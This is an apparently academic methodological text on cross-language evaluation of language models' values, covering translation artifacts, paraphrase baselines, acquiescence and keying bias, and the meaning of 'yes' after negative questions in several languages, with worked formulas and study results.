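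The language also changed how the models ranked. Of the ten pairs that the five models form, four switched order on each axis between English and Spanish. Between English and French, four switched on the economic axis and five on the social axis. These counts make the changes look larger than they are. All four economic reversals in Spanish come from Mistral Large, which moved from the furthest right of the five models to the furthest left. The three GPT models are within 0.063 units of one another on the English economic axis, far too close for their order to be meaningful. Such small gaps may help explain why Didenko and colleagues found a stable ranking between English and Russian and this study did not.

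The researchers also audited all 62 official Spanish items for changes in meaning before looking at any answers, and flagged ten. Those ten items make up 16% of the questionnaire and account for 17% of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, little more than their share of the items. Removing them did not reverse any robust shift. Either translation errors were not the main cause, or the audit missed the errors that mattered. Five items produced 57% of the movement on the economic axis, and the flagged items overlapped only partly with the largest contributors.

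### New translations, new wordings and a second questionnaire

Levy Yeyati and colleagues then translated the English questionnaire into Spanish and French with DeepL, a machine translation system. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 items differently from the official one. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their sign and remained robust. The exception, Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, shrank from −1.719 to −1.188. Six other shifts became robust only with the new translations, so relying on a single official version can hide differences as well as create them.

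To vary the wording within each language, the researchers translated all three official versions into German and back. The table shows the Spanish–English shifts under the three sets of questionnaires. Positive numbers mean the Spanish answers were further right or more authoritarian, and bold marks the robust shifts.

| Model | Economic, official | Economic, DeepL | Economic, reworded | Social, official | Social, DeepL | Social, reworded |
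|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | **2.125** | **2.656** | −0.031 | 0.641 | 0.333 | −0.731 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | **−1.906** | **−1.462** | **−1.372** | **−1.410** |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | 0.250 | **−1.031** | −0.577 | −0.244 | −0.192 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | 0.594 | **−1.469** | −0.410 | −0.321 | **−1.256** |
| Mistral Large | **−1.719** | −1.188 | **−1.562** | **−1.205** | **−1.321** | **−1.231** |

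GPT-3.5's shift to the economic right in Spanish remained with a new Spanish translation but disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions in both languages. Qwen-2.5 had shown no robust shift between any two languages with the official questionnaires, but now had one on each axis. Across all three language pairs, 11 of the original 13 shifts remained robust with the same sign.

The new English wording probably explains much of the change on the economic axis. It moved four of the five models to the right, by 0.906 to 2.469 units. English is the reference point for both other languages, so when it moves right, Spanish and French both appear to move left. GPT-3.5's results fit this pattern. Its Spanish–English and French–English shifts both fell by about 2.2 units, while its Spanish–French shift hardly changed (−2.656 before and −2.625 after). The researchers collected the two sets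 of answers in separate sessions, so they don't attribute the whole change to wording. Still, a tester who retranslates only the foreign versions can't find a problem in the English wording.

On the second instrument, the Political Coordinates Test from the website IDRlabs, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved to the economic left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right. With the standard questionnaires, only Mistral Large had the same robust economic shift on both tests. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in an earlier working paper, *Same Model, Different Politics?*, note that IDRlabs publishes no comparable weights, so they had to devise their own.

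With the neutral instruction alone, Mistral's Spanish–English shifts in that working paper are −1.750 on the economic axis and −1.265 on the social axis, very close to the later study's results. The neutral findings therefore held up in a second round of data collection, at a different temperature. The working paper's headline figures seem to contradict the later study because they show clear shifts for Qwen on both axes and none for Mistral. However, those figures average over six instructions, five of which told the model to answer as a supporter of an Argentine political movement, and these personas changed which models appeared to shift.

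### What retranslation leaves untested

Retranslation addresses only the part of an observed difference that is due to translation, so answering habits still affect the result. The study always used a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree". If a model favours high numbers more in French than in English, or agrees more readily with any statement in French, the resulting shift will remain however the questions are translated. The forced format has a similar drawback, because a model that would decline or qualify its answer in one language still has to choose a number.

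Rewording the items by translating them into German and back can introduce errors, and it left nine English items unchanged, including two of those that contributed most on the social axis. DeepL produced both the rewordings and the new translations, so any systematic tendency in its output affects both. The study still gives good evidence that the official translations are not the main source of the shifts, but it doesn't establish how large the language effect is. It also tested only two foreign languages, which are both widely used and closely related to each other.

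### Translation errors in tests with right answers

The effect of bad translation is easier to measure on knowledge tests, because their questions have correct answers. Thellmann and colleagues compared eight models' answers to machine-translated questions with and without translation errors, controlling for whether the model had answered the English version correctly. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among questions answered correctly in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the cases, which implies an overall drop in accuracy of about 4.3 points.

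The models' estimated ranking without translation errors was almost identical to the observed one. This may not hold for value surveys. An error in a knowledge test usually makes the question harder for every model, so all the scores fall together. In a value survey, an error can push answers in either direction and may affect models differently.

Answer options need the same care as questions. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained separate English and Spanish models on the same texts, translated for the Spanish ones. On a science test, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Much lower scores leave less room for a gap, but the researchers also reduced the gaps by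 giving every option several wordings and counting the most probable one. A survey that reads the probability of a complete answer such as "rather important" could also show a false language difference if that wording is less common in one language.

Errors also don't fall evenly across items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines three properties of test questions: difficulty, discrimination (how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones), and guessing (the chance that a very weak test-taker gets it right). Difficulty mostly carried over to the translated versions, though a third to a half of the items shifted significantly after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. Discrimination did not carry over, and guessing fell in between. Difficulty and discrimination correspond roughly to the starting point ν and the unit λ in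 the measurement invariance formula.

### Removing the badly translated items

One remedy is to keep only the good translations and check whether the difference remains. Kumar did this with ten small open models and 362 English items on stereotypes, which he machine-translated into seven languages. A score of 0.5 means that a model assigns equal probability to the stereotyped sentence and its opposite. The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language, down to 0.505 in Swahili. Rewording the English items changed the English average by only about 0.008.

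Imperfect translations had a larger drop from English (0.033) than faithful ones (0.018), but removing them changed the overall result very little. The drop beyond what rewording produced was 0.020 for all translations and 0.018 for the faithful ones alone. For Hindi, it went from 0.029 to 0.028.

Filtering weakened the results for other languages. The French drop fell from 0.016 to 0.004 and the Swahili one from 0.028 to 0.015. Korean kept most of its drop, but with only 197 items left it was no longer statistically significant. An average drop across languages can therefore remain after filtering even when most individual languages no longer show clear evidence of one. Filtering also leaves different items in each language. The judge passed 82% of the French translations but only 55% of the Korean ones, which it often rejected because the two Korean sentences differed in politeness. Testers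 who filter should compare languages using only the items that passed in all of them.

Kumar also compared scores on individual items. A model's score on an English item had a correlation of 0.48 with its score on a reworded English version, but only 0.23 with its score on a translation. Counting only translations the judge rated faithful raised this to just 0.27. Yet the correlation between Hindi items and their reworded Hindi versions was 0.84, so the Hindi scores were not simply noisy. The models may hold different associations in Hindi, or translation may change what an item expresses in ways that the judge, which was not a native speaker, missed. Kumar's data can't separate these explanations.

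### Choosing between official, human and machine versions

A survey's official translation is best for comparing a model with people, because the respondents answered that exact wording. Official versions exist for the large value surveys, and researchers have assembled corpora of human-translated European questionnaires. However, models have probably seen these translations in training. National teams may also have adapted a question to local institutions, which helps respondents but means the question's content differs between languages.

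For new items, a human translation followed by a review is the safest starting point, although models may score higher on an LLM translation. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models on identical questions in human and LLM translations. The models did better on the LLM version in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On one reading test, accuracy was 94.1% with the human translations, 97.7% with the LLM translations and 98.8% in English, possibly because LLM translations stay closer to the English. That may remove a translation problem, but in a value survey it could also hide a real language effect by keeping English phrasing in the translated questions. Machine translation is reasonable for a second version, or for a first draft that native speakers then correct.

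One translation of a question is not enough, because the tester can't tell whether a gap between the model's scores in the two languages comes from the language or from the translation. With two independent translations, the tester can average the two gaps and use half the difference between them as a rough standard error for translation. For example, gaps of 0.5 and 0.3 points give 0.4 ± 0.1, while gaps of 0.8 and 0 give 0.4 ± 0.4. An error estimate from two translations is crude, so a third is needed if the gaps differ widely.

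In the Political Compass data, the five models' scores shifted between the official English and Spanish versions by an average of 0.80 units on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis, ignoring direction. Replacing the official Spanish version with DeepL's translation changed a model's shift by an average of 0.51 units on the economic axis and 0.19 on the social axis, though some of this change was variation between runs. The shift between languages was much larger than the change between translations only on the social axis.

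Comparing two translations works only if they are made independently. A second translator who edits the first version will keep many of its errors, and two AI systems may both follow English phrasing too closely, so a person should write at least one version. The tester should run both versions in full and send the items with the largest differences to bilingual reviewers. The English questions also need a second wording, because a peculiarity in the original affects the comparison with every other language.

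## Rewording the questions within one language

A translation changes the wording of a question as well as its language. To put "How important is family in your life?" into German, a translator must choose a word for "important", a sentence structure and a degree of formality. Someone who rewrites the question in English makes similar choices. If a model's English score moves by half a point whenever the question is reworded, a half-point gap between English and German is weak evidence of a language effect.

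A tester can measure the effect of wording by writing several equivalent versions of the questionnaire in one language and seeing how much the score varies between them. That variation, the paraphrase baseline, is the noise floor for the comparison between languages. In the Political Compass study, new English wording alone moved four of the five models to the right.

### How many versions a comparison needs

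Suppose that equivalent English versions of a questionnaire give average scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, that versions in the other language vary by the same amount, and that there is no language effect at all. A tester who uses one version per language is comparing two scores that wording has moved independently, so the variances add up:

standard deviation of the difference = √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42

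A gap of 0.4 points or more would then appear about one time in three. If the tester averages over k versions in each language, the standard deviation becomes

√(0.3²/k + 0.3²/k)

which is 0.19 for five versions. A gap of 0.4 would now appear by chance less than 4% of the time.

That figure is right only if the 0.3 is known, but the tester has to estimate it, and five versions give a poor estimate. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.18 to 0.86. With the t distribution, which accounts for this uncertainty, the chance of a gap of 0.4 rises to about 7%. Even if the 0.3 were exact and wording were the only source of error, the tester would need about six versions per language for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 points, and sixteen for a true gap of 0.3.

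Rewording is more likely to move a questionnaire's average by as much as 0.3 points if it shifts the items in the same direction. If it shifts each of 40 items by about 0.5 points in unrelated directions, the shifts mostly cancel, and the average moves by only about 0.08 points (0.5/√40). New instructions or new names for the answer options can shift all 40 items the same way, so a tester who rewords only the items will underestimate the baseline.

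The example also assumes that wording matters equally in both languages, which the tester should check. One way is to translate each of the five English versions separately and compute the gap between the languages for each pair. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the five gaps divided by √5, which doesn't depend on that assumption. This fails if different English versions get the same translation. A translator may use the same German word for "important" and "significant", for example, leaving only two or three distinct German versions. In that case, native speakers should write the German versions themselves.

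### Building and checking a paraphrase set

A good set of rewordings varies what a translator could vary, such as the verb, the sentence structure and the instructions, and keeps the number and order of the answer options fixed. Questions that use the opposite term belong in a separate set. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) includes an example from PaLM, an older Google model, with versions that ask how "important" or how "unimportant" religion is. The thesis's benchmark averages over sets of prompts because single prompts gave unstable results.

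Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases and then check them by hand, though how strictly they check varies a lot. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, generated five paraphrases for each of 200 opinion questions. One of the two authors reviewed them and corrected about 7%. Their sample question asks whether higher education should be free for students. Two of its accepted paraphrases ask whether free access would be "fair" and whether students should have "the right" to it. Someone could think free university is fair and still oppose it as a poor use of public money.

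Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, applied a stricter standard. Two of them read the English questions that GPT-4 had written, and they also reviewed all the English paraphrases. They removed three of the 657 paraphrases on controversial topics. They removed one of these because asking whether the government "should" offer undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship differs from asking whether this is the government's "responsibility". They also recruited 546 annotators, mainly to check the Chinese, German and Japanese versions, and asked them whether all the questions in a set asked the same thing. The annotators said yes significantly more often than chance, but this is a weak test, since a set can pass it with several flawed paraphrases.

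Reviewers can judge paraphrases more precisely by trying to describe a reasonable person who would answer the two versions differently. If they can, the versions are different questions. They should do this before anyone has seen the model's answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to reject the paraphrases that produced awkward results.

Averaging over the finished set is simple. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) defines the probability that a model chooses action a in scenario x as

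p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(a | z(x)) · p(z)

where Z is the set of question forms, z(x) is the scenario in one of those forms, and p(z) is the weight of that form. With equal weights, a model that says "yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 under three wordings scores 0.6. The weights deserve some thought, because three versions that differ only in a comma would count three times. The tester should also report the spread. A model with a probability of 0.6 under every wording has the same average, but its answer doesn't depend on the wording.

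### How much rewording changes the answers

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They made ten kinds of change, some to the question, some to the answer options, and one to both. The change in scale length had two forms, so each question had twelve conditions including the original. They asked each model for 25 replies to each question in each condition, or 167,400 simulated interviews in all.

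Gemini 1.5 Flash paraphrased each question once, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The original item on family, for example, asks the respondent to indicate how important each of several aspects of life is, lists the four answers and then names "Family". The paraphrase opens with "How important is family to you?" and names only the two ends of the scale. The table shows, for three of the changes, the percentage of questions on which the distribution of a model's 25 replies stayed exactly the same.

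| Model | Letters swapped within words | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 58 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73 | 60 | 55 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 61 | 71 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 71 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 55 | 44 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 50 | 65 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 32 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 23 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 13 | 2 |

An exact match is a very strict test. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time has only about a 12% chance of producing the same counts in two sets of 25 replies to the same question. The small Llama models answered most erratically, so chance explains part of their low percentages. It can't explain much for Mistral, Phi and Yi. On the ten-point questions, these three always gave the same answer to a given prompt, so any difference there came from the changed prompt.

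Some of the instability was in how often the models answered at all. The share of replies that were invalid or "Don't know" rose from 6.5% with the original wording to 35.5% with the paraphrases for Yi, and from 11.6% to 28.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Most models also kept their answer distribution less often when questions had more options. Llama 3.3 70B kept its distribution for 83% of the paraphrased questions with three options and 48% of those with four. The three-option and four-option questions also differ in other ways, so the number of options may not be the only reason. The experiment's main weakness as a baseline is that it used only one paraphrase per question. If an answer changed, we can't tell whether the model is sensitive to wording in general or that paraphrase was faulty. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting model may have changed the meaning of some questions.

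Changing the answer scale can also change a model's answers. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, paired each of 1,235 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion-poll questions, with five reworded answer scales. They tested eight open-weight models from four families, both as base models, which have learned only to continue text, and after instruction tuning. Tuning cut the variance of the responses by about half. Base models sometimes reversed their position on the same question when the scale changed. The experiment also varied the number of options, the direction of the scale and the order of the answers, so testers can't use its results to estimate the effect of wording alone.

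Opinion questions may be harder to answer consistently than factual ones. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three factual tests with three sets of belief questions: the Political Compass, the World Values Survey and ValueBench. They used models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer. Across all kinds of prompt change, this share averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions.

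The difference was smaller when only the wording changed. Paraphrasing gave 0.938 for factual and 0.888 for belief questions, and replacing single words with near-synonyms gave 0.938 and 0.933. Changing the order of the options lowered both scores far more. However, the study paraphrased the instruction and left the survey question unchanged. The 0.888 doesn't measure how much a model's answer would change if someone reworded a survey question, such as one about abortion, so it can't serve as a baseline for a translated item.

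### Why earlier work found more consistency

Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024. Their dataset has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They used the same measure of inconsistency for paraphrases and translations, and found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent across both. On paraphrases, these models were at least as consistent as 81 people who answered all versions of the same questions.

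Model size explains part of the disagreement. In the experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues, the share of answer distributions that survived paraphrasing fell from 66% for the largest Llama model to 2% for the smallest. But Phi-3.5 mini, which is also small, did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so size isn't the whole explanation. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that alignment and reasoning design matter more than size, but their data can't confirm this because the sizes of three of their five models are not public. All the models in the table are now well behind the best available, and testers have to measure the baseline again for each new model.

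Consistency also depends on the topic. When Moore and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model different questions about the same topic, its inconsistency was about 0.4 for euthanasia and 0 for women's rights, on a scale where a complete reversal between two answers scores about 0.46. Their human participants' consistency varied by topic too. Answers to paraphrased questions were likewise more consistent on uncontroversial subjects, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. A baseline measured on uncontroversial questions would therefore be too low for a survey about abortion and religion, so the baseline should come from the same items as the comparison between languages.

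Differences between measures matter just as much. Moore and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters and compared them with a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ordinary version takes the average of two distributions, computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and averages the results. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A drop in the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45% gives a divergence of only 0.007, while a drop from 95% to 55% gives 0.17. Counting changed answers would reverse this ranking, because only the first drop changes which answer is more likely.

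A base model that stays near 50% whatever the question has low divergence, so it can look very consistent without having a clear view. This may help explain why Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than tuned ones in most comparisons, while Kandlinger and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies also tested different changes, with one rewording the questions and the other altering the answer scales.

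Counting matching answers can mislead too. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" at random to five paraphrases of each question. On average, 69% of its answers will still agree with the majority answer for that question, because the majority always includes at least three of the five. A model that says "yes" to almost everything will score even higher. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

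If a model's answer is "yes" 90% of the time, two unrelated answers agree 82% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. If its answer is "yes" half the time, the same observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

Alhetelah and Ahmad found that the best models matched the majority answer about 90% of the time. The two weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, matched it less often, but their rates were still high. The models differed much more in kappa, calculated between their answers to the original questions and their answers to the paraphrases. Kappa was 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.64 for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, and 0.31 for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Moore and colleagues had counted a Llama 3 model of the same size among the relatively consistent ones.

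### When a different answer is a reasonable response

No paraphrase is perfectly equivalent to the original, so some of this instability may be a proper response to a changed question. A model that supports free university but is less likely to call it a right may be responding to a real difference in meaning. Kamal and colleagues add that a model may treat wording or labels as evidence about how it should respond. A factual question with a fixed answer leaves less room for this.

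The objection that paraphrases are not perfectly equivalent is less damaging to the baseline than to claims that models have no stable values. Translations are not perfectly equivalent to their originals either. If a small shift in meaning changes the score in English, a similar shift can occur in the German version, and the tester wants the baseline to include it. The tester has to avoid paraphrases that depart further from the original than a competent translation would, because they inflate the baseline and can hide a real language effect.

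Edits that can't change the meaning help separate the two explanations. In the table above, swapping letters within words altered the answer distribution for 24% of the questions with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 34% for paraphrasing. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 27% and 45%. So the answers vary a good deal even when the question's meaning stays the same. The comparison is rough, since the misspelt versions were hard to read and may have confused the models in other ways.

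*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) reports a more direct check, in which people and five models received the same reworded instructions. The tasks were rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it, so the results concern values only indirectly. Each person saw only one version of the instructions per task, and ten people rated each text under each version. The researchers then measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the one under the original instructions.

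Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms produced a distance of 0.44 for people and between 0.35 and 0.48 for the models. Both groups responded strongly, which suggests that the new labels had changed the task. Adding "or" before the last label produced a distance of only 0.02 to 0.04 for the models. The distance for people was 0.32, but it was close to that for nearly every other change, probably because the groups had only ten people each. The added "or" had no statistically significant effect on people. Such a check on survey questions needs far more than ten respondents per version, or the noise will hide moderate shifts. Asking each person all the versions, as Moore and colleagues did, requires fewer people, but respondents may remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

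A tester who can't afford a human sample can check whether a new wording moves most models' ratings in the same direction. If it lowers nearly every model's rating, it may contain a stronger word, and bilingual or native reviewers should look at it again. If it raises some ratings and lowers others, unstable models are the more likely cause. This is weaker evidence than human answers, because models trained on similar text can share quirks.

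Li and colleagues' comparison also suggests which paraphrases to keep. If a paraphrase shifts people's answers as well as the model's, the tester should remove it or treat it as a separate question. If it shifts only the model's answers, the tester should keep it, because removing it would make the baseline too low and make a gap between two languages look more convincing than it is.

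## Agreement habits and what "yes" means in each language

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Paraphrasing a statement can't reveal this tendency, because every paraphrase takes the same position. A model that agrees too readily will accept "The state should reduce income differences" in every wording, and its answers will look stable. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the effect in people.

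To expose the habit, a tester asks each item in both keyings, meaning once with each of two opposite terms or claims. "The state should leave income differences alone" is the reverse-keyed partner of the statement above. Someone with a clear view agrees with one and disagrees with the other, while someone who simply agrees accepts both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the average answers to the two kinds of item as

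forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 2m − θ + b

where θ is the trait the questionnaire is after, m the midpoint of the scale and b the response bias. Half the difference between the averages, added to m, gives θ. Half their sum, minus m, gives b.

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward items and 3.4 on reverse items in one language, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3.4 and its bias is 0.8. In another language the averages are 3.6 and 2.8, so the trait score is again 3.4 but the bias is 0.2. A tester who used only the forward items would report a gap of 0.6 points between the languages, all of it due to the habit of agreeing.

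### Agreement with opposite statements in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire measures five traits, with nearly as many reverse items as forward ones. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", so across people the forward and reverse averages correlate negatively, from −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the trait. Across models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

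The covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so its sign shows which source of variation is larger. The researchers used the correlation ρ to calculate the share of the variation due to bias, (1 + ρ)/2. It was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

These percentages describe differences between models, not the content of a single answer. Models that developers have trained to have similar manners may differ little in the trait itself, in which case even a moderate bias accounts for most of the variation between them. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the sample, were closer to people than the percentages suggest. Their typical bias matched the median person's on two of the five traits and was about double on two others.

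The bias also makes one-sided questionnaires look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking, for 29 instruments in all. On those with few or no reverse items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the correlation fell to about zero. Across all 29, the share of reverse items correlated with apparent consistency at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. Consistent answers to a one-sided values questionnaire are therefore weak evidence that the model holds the value.

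None of the instruments measured moral or political values, so the exact figures may not apply to tests of those values. A newer audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), also found a weak response to keying, with every model separating forward from reverse wording less sharply than people did.

### A lean towards "yes", "no" or neither

"Acquiescence" only partly describes what models do. In Meyer and colleagues' data, some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, although he had expected them to agree too often. He gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a neutral choice ("Valid" or "Void") and then in yes/no form. In English, the plain yes/no version produced between 31% and 203% more answers equivalent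 to the second option. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

Braun's counts don't support a habit of answering "no". A consistent model answers "no" to exactly one of the questions "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so "no" should make up half of its answers to the pair. In the English data, it made up 51% of GPT-4o's answers and 35–40% for the other four models, which therefore leaned towards "yes". Braun reached the opposite conclusion because he compared "no" answers to the "disagree" question with choices of the second option in the neutral version, although "no" to that question corresponds to the first option. The yes/no format clearly changed the answers, but the change looks more like a shift towards rejecting the proposition than a preference for the word "yes" or "no".

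Separating a model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" from its moral judgment takes a more elaborate design. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families about twenty moral dilemmas, varying whether the question used "approve" or "oppose" and which answer came first. Another version replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, where the largest possible magnitude is 1. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and its position among the answers accounted for the rest.

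GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in yes/no form, with a keying bias of −0.08. With neutral labels, though, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In the yes/no version, a pull away from the word "yes" may have cancelled this out. A keying bias near zero can therefore result from two opposing habits.

Low keying bias can also mean the items were too easy. Huang found large biases on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and almost none where it had a firm view, so a tester should measure keying bias on contested items as well. Averaging over both keyings still gave a usable judgment. Decisions the models wrote in their own words had a median correlation of 0.87 with those averages, and also with ratings on numerical scales.

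### What "yes" means after a negative question

Reversing an item by adding "not" creates a new problem, because languages differ in what "yes" means after a negative question. Kameyama (2013), in *A Question-Answering System in Negative Questions of English, French and Japanese*, describes the standard patterns, and also covers German *doch*. Applied to the question "Does he not drink coffee?", they give these answers:

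| Language | He drinks coffee | He does not drink coffee |
|---|---|---|
| English | yes | no |
| Japanese | *iie* ("no") | *hai* ("yes") |
| German | *doch* | *nein* |
| French | *si* | *non* |

English has a polarity-based system, in which "yes" goes with a positive sentence and "no" with a negative one. Japanese has a truth-based system, in which *hai* confirms what the question assumes. German and French have a special word for contradicting a negative. Holmberg, in *The syntax of yes and no*, finds that polarity-based and truth-based systems are about equally common among the world's languages.

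Speakers don't follow these patterns strictly. Holmberg notes that a bare English "yes" to "Does he not drink coffee?" either means that he doesn't or is unclear, and speakers usually add "he does" if they mean that he drinks it. When Kameyama asked fifteen English speakers about "Didn't you lift a finger to help him?", nine accepted "No, I did" as an answer. In Japanese, the meaning of *hai* depends on what the questioner expects. When someone asks a question like "Aren't you hungry?" and expects that the other person is, *hai* means "Yes, I am."

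Suppose a survey asks "Do you not oppose abortion?" in Japanese, and a model answers *hai* ("yes") to mean that it doesn't oppose it. A program that always counts "yes" as affirming the verb, here "oppose", will record opposition. Negative questions such as "Wouldn't you say...?" are risky in English too. Braun points out that Tjuatja and colleagues used this form in 2024 to test models for acquiescence, which left the meaning of some "yes" answers unclear.

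### The same judgment with fewer "yes" answers

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured how much this matters for models. They collected 1.1 million replies to questions about short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They tested eight models: three Claude, two GPT, one Mistral, one Qwen and one Gemini. Of the 105 stories, 85 came from a published collection with human ratings of how wrong each act was, and the researchers wrote the other 20. The Korean and French tests covered only 45 stories. The question templates were written separately in each language rather than translated.

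Each story came with several kinds of question. The plain form was "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the negative form was "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Other forms named both terms ("wrong or right?") or added "or not?" Every question also appeared with the opposite term. Depending on the instruction, the model replied with a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with "yes" or "no", or a letter standing for a full proposition such as "I oppose what Elsa did."

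The researchers choose one proposition as the reference, for example "It was wrong." Let q_p be the share of clear answers that assert it when the question names that term ("Was it wrong?"), and q_np the share that assert it when the question names the opposite ("Was it right?"). Then

judgment = (q_p + q_np) / 2

keying bias = (q_p − q_np) / 2

The following invented example has 100 replies to each question in two languages.

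| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| "Was it wrong?" | 70 yes, 30 no | 50 yes, 50 no |
| "Was it right?" | 30 yes, 70 no | 10 yes, 90 no |
| q_p | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| q_np | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Judgment | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Keying bias | 0 | −0.20 |
| Total "yes" | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

The model condemns the act equally often in both languages but answers "yes" far less often in B. A tester who asked only "Was it wrong?" would therefore find 20 points less condemnation in B, while one who asked only "Was it right?" would find 20 points more.

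In the actual replies to plain questions, the keying bias favoured "no" for every model in every language. It averaged −0.11, so about 39% of the answers were "yes", compared with 50% for an unbiased model. Averaged over languages, the bias ranged from −0.05 for the two GPT models to −0.19 for Qwen. More than half of the variation came from particular combinations of model and language, so a tester can't correct for the bias with one fixed adjustment per model or per language.

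Having models answer with letters that stand for propositions avoids the words "yes" and "no" but introduces a smaller bias. Models tended to pick the proposition containing the term named in the question, by 0.08 on average and by 0.20 for Mistral. Reversing the order of the options doesn't remove this bias, because it is separate from the models' slight preference for the second-listed option.

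The formulas work only if the two terms are true opposites. A model that considers an act harmless but not exactly right can sensibly answer "no" to both questions, and the formulas will count this as bias. That may help explain why the lean towards "no" was strongest for the acceptable acts. Averaging also works less well near the ends of the scale. If a model condemns an act 95% of the time, a lean towards "no" can raise one share by at most 5 points but can lower the other by much more, so the average falls.

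### Two readings of the same reply

Huang and colleagues scored the yes/no replies in two ways. A fixed rule used only the opening word, counting "yes", *doch* and *si* as affirming the term in the question. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, classified each reply by the proposition that the whole sentence asserted. Each method gives a profile for each model in each language, which is the list of judgment scores for all the stories. The table shows median correlations between profiles across the 48 combinations of model and language, and the average difference per story on a scale from 0 to 1.

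| Comparison | Correlation | Difference per story |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question: opening word and sentence of the same reply | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Negative question: opening word and sentence of the same reply | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Negative question: those sentences and free sentences from other replies | 0.94 | 0.07 |

For negative questions, the opening words and the sentences of the same replies gave clearly different profiles. The sentences closely matched what the models wrote when they could start however they liked, so the instruction to begin with "yes" or "no" had hardly changed the judgments. The error came from the rule that converted the opening word into a judgment, so collecting more replies wouldn't fix it.

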